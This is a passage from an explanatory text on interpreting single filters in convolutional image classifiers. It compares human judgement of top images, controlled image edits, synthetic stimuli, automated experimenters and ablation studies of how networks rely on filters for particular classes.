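The 92% is weaker support for top images than it looks, because the task was about as easy as possible. As Borowski and colleagues point out, the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the filter's range. For the vehicle filter, the choice might be between a lorry seen from the side and a frog on a leaf. People who thought the filter detected wheels, road or horizontal edges would all choose the lorry, so a correct answer doesn't show that they had identified the feature.

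Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) made the choice harder in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They first repeated the easy version on 767 units from nine networks, and people chose correctly about 80% of the time when the examples were photographs. None of the newer or larger networks was easier to understand than InceptionV1. For two of the networks, they then replaced the extreme photographs with less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activation. Accuracy dropped sharply even at this first step, and it fell almost to chance with generated examples.

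The 99th percentile is less extreme than it sounds, because about 12,000 of ImageNet's training images lie above it. People who have studied a unit's nine top images therefore have trouble predicting even responses that are well above the moderate range. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the harder photographs should show the same kind of behaviour as the easy ones, because the units' activations tailed off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. However, this is weak evidence, because responses to two unrelated features can easily combine to form a smooth tail.

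Tests with people are too expensive for whole networks. The researchers estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. They published their participants' responses so that others could develop an automatic measure. They also tried two simple measures themselves, how concentrated the activation is within the feature map and how rarely the unit is active, but neither predicted how well people understood a unit.

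An earlier paper, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), tested whether people could tell which part of a picture matters to a filter. The researchers took photographs that strongly excited a filter in InceptionV1 and made two copies of each. They placed a plain square where it reduced the filter's response the most in one copy and the least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the filter. This task is much closer to what a hypothesis about wheels or road has to predict.

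People got 60% right without any examples and 66% to 67% with them, whether the examples were photographs, generated images or a mixture. The two lead researchers did only slightly better, and always choosing the copy that left the main object visible gave 63%, so the examples helped very little. The result may understate what people understood, because covering part of an image with a square of fixed size is a crude test, and accuracy tended to be higher when the two positions differed more in their effect. Still, it is a good reason not to trust one's own sense of which part of a picture excites a filter, especially since running the altered picture through the network takes a fraction of a second.

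### Editing the photographs

An edit changes one feature and leaves the rest of the picture alone, which breaks the link between features that normally appear together. Every edit also does some damage of its own, however, so each one needs a control that does similar damage without touching the feature in question. For the four candidate features of the vehicle filter, a reasonable set would be:

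| Edit | Control | Result that counts against a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Cover all the wheels | Cover equal areas of bodywork | No larger fall than in the control: not wheels |
| Paste wheels into fields and rooms | Paste in pieces of bodywork of the same size | No larger rise than in the control: not wheels alone |
| Move the vehicle onto a lawn | Move it onto a different road | No larger fall than in the control: not road surface |
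| Paste a plain box into other scenes | Paste in an oval of the same area and shade | No larger rise than in the control: not boxy outlines |
| Turn the picture on its side | Mirror it left to right | No larger fall than in the control: not horizontal edges |
| Remove the colour | Keep the colour but lower the contrast | A much larger fall: none of the four is sufficient, because none involves colour |

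The effect of an edit is the filter's score on the control minus its score on the edited picture, averaged over a few dozen photographs. If the filter scores 10 on the original, 8 with part of the door covered (the control) and 4 with the wheels covered, then covering the wheels lowers the score by 8 − 4 = 4. Comparing the edited picture with the original would give 6, which includes the drop of 2 from covering anything at all.

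Covering the wheels shows whether the filter needs something in that part of the picture, but the patch also hides the place where the tyre meets the road, so the filter could be detecting that instead. Pasting wheels into an image shows whether wheels alone are enough to excite the filter. If it responds to wheels on tarmac but not to wheels in mid-air, contact between wheel and road is a better description than wheels. Pasting can also reveal features that suppress the filter, as when adding foliage to a picture of a car lowers the score.

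The edits can easily go wrong. A grey rectangle over the wheels adds two long horizontal edges, which may excite a filter that detects such edges and hide the effect of covering the sill. Blurring the patch's border, or filling the area with texture from its surroundings, reduces the problem. Covering only one of two wheels may not change the activation score if the score is the maximum of the feature map. Turning a picture on its side also turns the road and the sky, so a drop in activation is weaker evidence that the filter detects horizontal edges than an unchanged activation would be that it doesn't.

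### Drawing the stimuli from scratch

Real photographs limit what one can vary, because nobody can find pictures of the same car with the sill at every angle. A short program, however, can draw a dark bar at any angle, length and contrast. Researchers have run an unusually complete set of such tests on the curve detectors in InceptionV1, which Olah and colleagues use as an example of a meaningful feature. One early layer has ten of these detectors, each for a different orientation.

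A class tally would have been misleading here, because many of the images that most excite one of the ten filters are clocks, whose rims are clear curves. To check what the filter responds to at other activation levels, a researcher hand-labelled over 800 images, drawn in equal numbers from successive bands of activation. Without seeing the activations, he sorted the images into curves, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves facing the wrong way. The groups separated well by activation. Strong activations came with clear curves, and curves facing the wrong way produced the most negative values before the ReLU.

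But strong activations are very rare. The filter is active in only about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of the images labelled as curves produced little or no activation. This is probably due in part to labelling error, which has the most effect where there are the most images. The researchers also proposed weighting each level of activation by its size as well as its frequency. If a filter is at 100 in 9% of cases and at 900 in 1%, each level contributes 9 to its average output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total, which makes them the most important thing the filter detects. The researchers attributed the other 45% to labelling errors and noise, and when they traced the activations back to the previous layer, they found that many of the "unrelated" images contained faint curves.

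Next they rotated photographs that excited one of the filters. As its response faded, the response of the filter with the neighbouring orientation rose, and together the ten filters covered nearly every angle. Finally, they drew artificial curves of varying orientation and radius. Some of these drawings excited the filter up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The drawings contained no clocks, wheels or backgrounds, so the filter cannot be responding to some object that tends to contain curves. Changing the colour and brightness made little difference.

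The filter tolerates such a wide range of radii that it might have responded to any shape with the right orientation, so the researchers also drew angles made of two straight lines. These excited the filter partly when one of the lines matched the direction of the preferred curve, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corner. The filter therefore prefers curves but also responds to lines. Its response was also less stable than its description suggests, since barely visible changes to a drawing sometimes altered it by several standard deviations.

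The work took months instead of the expected week, so nobody will do it for every filter in a network. A smaller version is practical for the vehicle filter. One could make 180 images of a bar at 12 angles, 5 lengths and 3 contrasts, and add a few discs, boxes and patches of grey texture. If the edge hypothesis is right, the response should peak when the bar is horizontal and grow with its length, and the discs should produce little response. A strong response to the discs would make the wheel hypothesis plausible again.

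### Images synthesised to excite the filter

A computer can also search for the image that excites a filter most. The search starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in whichever direction raises the activation score:

$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial s(x)}{\partial x}$$

where x is the image, s is the score and η is the size of the step. Left to itself, the search tends to produce noisy patterns that mean nothing to people, so the usual methods add constraints that push the image towards something recognisable. An extra term can force a batch of images to differ from one another, which helps to bring out the second feature of a polysemantic filter.

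A synthesised image is useful because it should contain only what raises the score. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects feathers. Its top photographs would show whole birds, with beaks, claws and sky, while a synthesised image could show feathers alone. For the vehicle filter, an image of dark horizontal bars in rows, with no wheels, would support the edge hypothesis. For the curve detectors, the search produced curves every time, even when it was pushed to find something different. This is good evidence against a second feature that excites them about as strongly.

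Synthesised images are best used to suggest new candidates for what the filter detects, which one then tests with edits and drawings. They show only the extreme of the filter's range, often beyond any response that a photograph produces. The constraints also affect the result, so a recognisable shape may come partly from the method. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the usual settings did not carry over to networks other than InceptionV1, and that the best values sometimes differed between units in the same layer. In all three experiments with human participants, synthesised images helped people no more than photographs did, and usually less.

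### An automated experimenter

Since a person can't run all these tests on thousands of filters, researchers have tried using a language model to run them. MAIA lets the model examine a neuron's top images, generate new pictures, edit existing ones and see how the neuron responds before writing a description. In principle, it could cover the wheels and, based on the result, try a lawn next.

In the crowdsourced comparison above, its descriptions ranked last of the five methods on the ResNet-50 and third on the transformer. Oikarinen and colleagues had replaced its original language model with GPT-4o, which was newer and cheaper. The method still cost about 65 cents per neuron on the ResNet-50, and roughly a tenth of those neurons needed a second run because the first produced no description. They suspect it did poorly because it concentrates on images that strongly excite the neuron, which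 makes its descriptions too narrow, and because its quality varies more from neuron to neuron than that of simpler methods.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to MAIA, because the correlation measures how well a description fits ordinary photographs and does not measure how well it separates features that occur together, such as wheels and road. Stronger language models may also do better than GPT-4o. But an automatic experimenter needs the same safeguards as a human one, including a control for every edit and a final check on photographs it has not seen.

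## Whether the network uses the filter for the classes that excite it

A filter can respond strongly to trucks without helping the network recognise them. Its output affects the answer only through the weights that later layers apply to it. If those weights are close to zero, the filter has little effect on the answer. If other filters carry the same information, the network could recognise trucks without this one. If a weight is negative, a strong response counts as evidence against a class.

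This is easiest to see in a ResNet's last convolutional layer, because the network multiplies the average of each feature map by one weight per class. Guo and colleagues use this product to measure how much a filter contributes to a class's score. Suppose the vehicle filter were in that layer, with an average of 4 for both automobiles and trucks, and weights of 0.5 for truck and −0.5 for automobile. It would add 2 to the truck score and subtract 2 from the automobile score, whichever the picture showed. Automobiles could still lead its class counts, even though the filter would make them harder to recognise. If the weight were 0.5 for every class, all the scores would rise equally and the probabilities would not change, since they depend only on the differences between scores.

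Some filters probably contribute very little. *ChannelExplorer* (2025), which presents a tool for comparing filters' responses across classes, describes filters near the end of the Inception V3 network that respond sporadically to images of every class, mostly around the border. It suggests that removing them may not reduce accuracy.

Researchers ablate a mid-level filter, meaning they disable it, and see what the network then gets wrong. They can't read the filter's effect on a class from a single weight, because its output passes through several more layers.

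### Silencing a filter

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Run labelled images that the network was not trained on through the intact network, and record its accuracy for each class.
2. Set every value in the filter's feature map to zero, for every image. Leave the rest of the network alone and do not retrain it.
3. Run the same images again and calculate the change in accuracy for each class.
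4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a few dozen random filters from the same layer.

The safest method is to set the filter's activations to zero after the ReLU. Setting the filter's weights and bias to zero has the same effect in a simple network, but batch normalisation can turn the resulting zeros into another constant.

The random filters are necessary because silencing a filter will nearly always appear to hurt some class. Suppose that silencing a filter turns a random 2% of ImageNet's validation images from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right. Overall accuracy stays the same, but we should expect one or two of the 1,000 classes to lose a net total of at least five of their 50 images, a drop of at least 10 percentage points.

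Accuracy can miss real effects too, because it changes only when the network's answer does. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore also measures the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

$$\text{margin}=f_y(x)-\max_{c\neq y}f_c(x)$$

If silencing a filter reduces the correct class's margin over the other classes from 5 to 1, the network still gives the right answer.

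Replacing a filter's output with zero may itself cause errors if the later layers never received a zero from that filter in training, as when its output is between 4 and 6 for every image. Replacing the output with its average keeps the usual level and removes only the variation. But when Morcos and colleagues silenced growing numbers of filters in networks trained on CIFAR-10, using the average did more damage than using zero. A likely reason is that many filters are inactive for most images. If a filter's output is 10 for a tenth of the images and 0 for the rest, its average is 1, so the replacement adds a weak false signal to nine-tenths of the images. Zero is the better choice for a filter like this, but both are worth trying for a filter that is active on nearly every image.

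Ablation also underestimates a filter's importance when other filters can compensate for its loss. If two filters detect wheels and either is enough, silencing one changes nothing. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) showed that training affects how much a network depends on single filters. The paper describes an AlexNet trained with dropout, which switched off a random half of the fifth-layer filters at each step. Compared with a network trained without dropout, silencing one fifth-layer filter did much less damage to any single class, while silencing a fourth-layer filter did more.

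### Overall accuracy and single classes

Researchers disagree about whether class-selective filters matter more than others, and much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things.

Morcos and colleagues silenced units one at a time in three networks: a small non-convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They compared each unit's class selectivity index with the resulting change in the network's loss on test images. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.095 for the digit network and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network, where silencing the more selective filters tended to do less damage. Part of this could reflect depth, since early layers are less selective and silencing their filters did more damage. Within individual layers, the negative relationship appeared mostly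 in the early ones, and the later ones showed no relationship.

They concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network. They also noted that they had tested selectivity for classes, not features, so a filter that detects wheels on any vehicle could have a low selectivity index and still be important. Because their result is a trend across many filters and the loss is averaged over all classes, it can't show whether a particular filter matters for trucks.

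Zhou and colleagues replied that an average over classes hides large losses on a few of them. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, they silenced a fifth-layer unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 lowers the overall figure by 0.06 points. Silencing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

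For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, silencing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 percentage points. Each class had 200 test images, so this is a net loss of more than 20 correctly classified images, which is unlikely to happen so often by chance. Silencing random mixtures of units also lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class less than silencing single units did.

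The finding of Morcos and colleagues also held in the same network. Removing its more selective units lowered overall accuracy less but lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class more, so the two papers' results are compatible. This makes sense because a unit active for only a few classes has little effect on images of the others.

### The few filters that a class depends on

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, looked for the filters a network relies on to recognize a given class. They turned off each of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes, and ranked the filters by how much removing each one worsened the network's recognition of that class. They ranked the filters using training images and measured the combined effect of removing several on other images, to avoid picking filters that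 only seemed important by chance.

For "ski resort", the four most important filters detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, according to their Network Dissection labels. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, report that removing the snow filter alone lowers accuracy for the class by 9–10%. The results for groups of filters were:

| Filters silenced | Accuracy for ski resort (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
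|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The ski-resort column measures how well the network separates ski resorts from everything else, giving the two groups equal weight. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, the first three figures mean that it recognised about 63%, 28% and 7% of the ski resorts. The pattern held for the other classes. Silencing the 20 most important filters for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while silencing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

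The network also uses the 20 filters for scenes other than ski resorts. The 0.7-point fall in overall accuracy adds up to about 255 points across 365 equally large classes, and ski resort can account for at most 100 of them. Other classes must therefore have lost accuracy too, perhaps scenes with snow or mountains. Bau and colleagues also found that the filters with the clearest labels tended to be important to many classes, and that filters important to one class or none were harder to label.

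This is strong evidence that a few filters account for most of the layer's contribution to each class. But Bau and colleagues first chose the filters by how much damage their removal caused, then looked at what excited them. Most of the important filters responded more strongly to the classes they mattered for, which doesn't show that most filters with trucks among their top images matter for trucks.

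### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows how much a finished network relies on a filter, but not whether the network needed to develop selective filters in the first place. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos changed the training in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*. They added a term for selectivity to the loss that training reduces:

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification loss}-\alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

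Here $\overline{SI}$ is the selectivity index averaged over the filters in each layer and then over the layers. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 copies of each network at every setting.

With an 18-layer ResNet on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the results were:

| Training | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (α = 0) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
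| Selectivity penalised (α = −1) | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| Penalised more (α = −3) | 0.12 | about the same as ordinary |
| Selectivity rewarded (α = 5) | higher | about 25% |

A 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 kept its accuracy when its class selectivity fell by a factor of about 2.5, and lost only about 2 percentage points when selectivity fell by a factor of 20. The selectivity might instead have been spread over combinations of filters, so Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective ones and found that these combinations had become less selective too.

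These experiments show that networks can classify images well with much less class selectivity than they normally develop. But the experiments compare whole networks that learned different filters, so they don't show whether an ordinary network uses a selective filter it already has. A separate study, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), found that less selective networks were more robust to ordinary damage to images, but less robust to small changes designed to make them misclassify.

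If selective filters are largely unnecessary, it is unclear why networks develop them. To find out, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 networks over 90 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. It then fell quickly over the next few epochs in the first three of the network's four main stages, but stayed high in the last.

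A strong penalty on selectivity (α = −20) in the first three stages considerably lowered the final accuracy when it applied from the start of training, but made little difference when it began after five epochs. Waiting just one epoch avoided most of the harm. With a mild penalty (α = −1), the starting time hardly mattered, which fits the earlier finding that such penalties do no harm.

Ranadive and colleagues also silenced growing numbers of filters in the finished networks, at random or with the most selective first. Silencing random filters did more damage in the first three stages, and silencing selective ones did more in the last stage. They conclude that selective filters in the earlier stages are mostly left over from the start of training. That may be true of many mid-level filters, but they measured overall accuracy, so Zhou and colleagues' objection applies here too. A filter left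 over from early training could still be important for one class.

There is also some evidence that selective filters matter more in groups. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result of Morcos and colleagues for single units but found selectivity mildly beneficial when they silenced several units together. Duplicate filters could explain the difference.

### How well a filter's responses predict the damage

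If the network uses a filter for the classes that most excite it, silencing the filter should harm performance on those classes. Zhou and colleagues came close to testing this for single filters. They trained a simple statistical model to predict which of 365 classes would be harmed most by removing a fifth-layer filter, based on the filter's selectivity for every class. They trained the model on three networks and used it to make predictions for two others.

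A model trained to name the class from a filter's responses was right for 38.1% of the filters, compared with 0.3% for random guesses. Using the filter's overlap with labelled concepts instead gave 38.7%, or three more of the 512 filters. A filter's responses are therefore very informative about how the network uses it, but the trained model still names the wrong class for most filters, and counting the top classes by hand may well do worse.

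Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, tested directly whether a network uses groups of units to recognize the classes that excite them. They took an AlexNet that had learned from ImageNet images without labels and added a classifier for the 1,000 classes. They found units throughout the network that responded most to faces, bodies, scenes or written words, and silenced one group at a time. The more strongly a class had excited a group, the more accuracy the network tended to lose on that class when the group was silenced, with an average correlation of −0.57. Silencing random groups of the same size gave correlations near zero.

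The ten classes that depended most on the face units lost an average of 53 points of accuracy when those units were silenced, but gained 2 points when the scene units were. An answer counted as correct if the right class was among the network's first five guesses. The ten classes included several dog breeds and things often photographed with people, such as seat belts. A correlation of −0.57 explains about a third of the variation between classes. The link is probably weaker for a single filter, because silencing a whole group leaves fewer similar units to compensate.

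Newer studies also find that carefully chosen groups of units matter more than random ones. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports that silencing the groups of connected units it identified in transformers lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 for the same number of random units. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that in a network that processes sound, silencing neurons specific to certain emotions in speech lowered accuracy for anger and happiness. In a test on music, silencing 26 neurons shared by classical and jazz improved accuracy for country and pop, probably because those neurons had contributed to wrong answers.

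### Comparing the two lists of classes

To check whether a network uses a filter for the classes that excite it, one can proceed as follows:

1. List the classes that are enriched among the top images, and those with the highest average response.
2. Silence the filter and, on half of the held-out images, list the classes that lose or gain more accuracy than they do with any of 20 random filters from the same layer.
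3. Measure those changes on the other half, and note which wrong answers the network now gives.
4. Compare the two lists.

For the vehicle filter, the results might look like this (the changes are invented):

| Class | Images in top 100 | Change in accuracy, in points | Range for 20 random filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| automobile | 41 | +1.8 | −0.8 to +0.7 |
| truck | 37 | −6.4 | −0.9 to +0.6 |
| horse | 2 | −2.5 | −0.8 to +0.6 |

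Images of trucks excite the filter, and removing it makes the network worse at recognising trucks, so the network uses the filter for that class. This doesn't show which feature the filter detects, because removing a filter for wheels could reduce accuracy on trucks just as much as removing one for horizontal edges.

Automobiles excite the filter about as often as trucks do, but the network recognises automobiles slightly better without it. If removing the filter makes the network mistake many trucks for automobiles, the network probably treats the filter's response as evidence for trucks and against automobiles. Someone who saw only the class counts might call this an automobile filter and assume that it helps the network recognise automobiles.

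If silencing the filter had changed no class's accuracy, the network might not use it, or other filters might duplicate it. Silencing it together with the few filters that respond most similarly can help distinguish these cases. If truck accuracy then falls by much more than the sum of the losses from silencing each filter alone, the filters had been compensating for one another. If even the margins between class scores stay the same, the network probably makes little use of any of them.

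Horses are the opposite case, since the network classifies them less accurately without the filter but they hardly appear in the top 100. The filter may respond moderately to the long line of a horse's back, so the next step is to look at horse pictures from the middle of its output range. Repeating the test with the filter's average output in place of zero would also be useful. If the loss of accuracy disappears, the network may have depended only on the filter's usual level of output, not on any information about horses.
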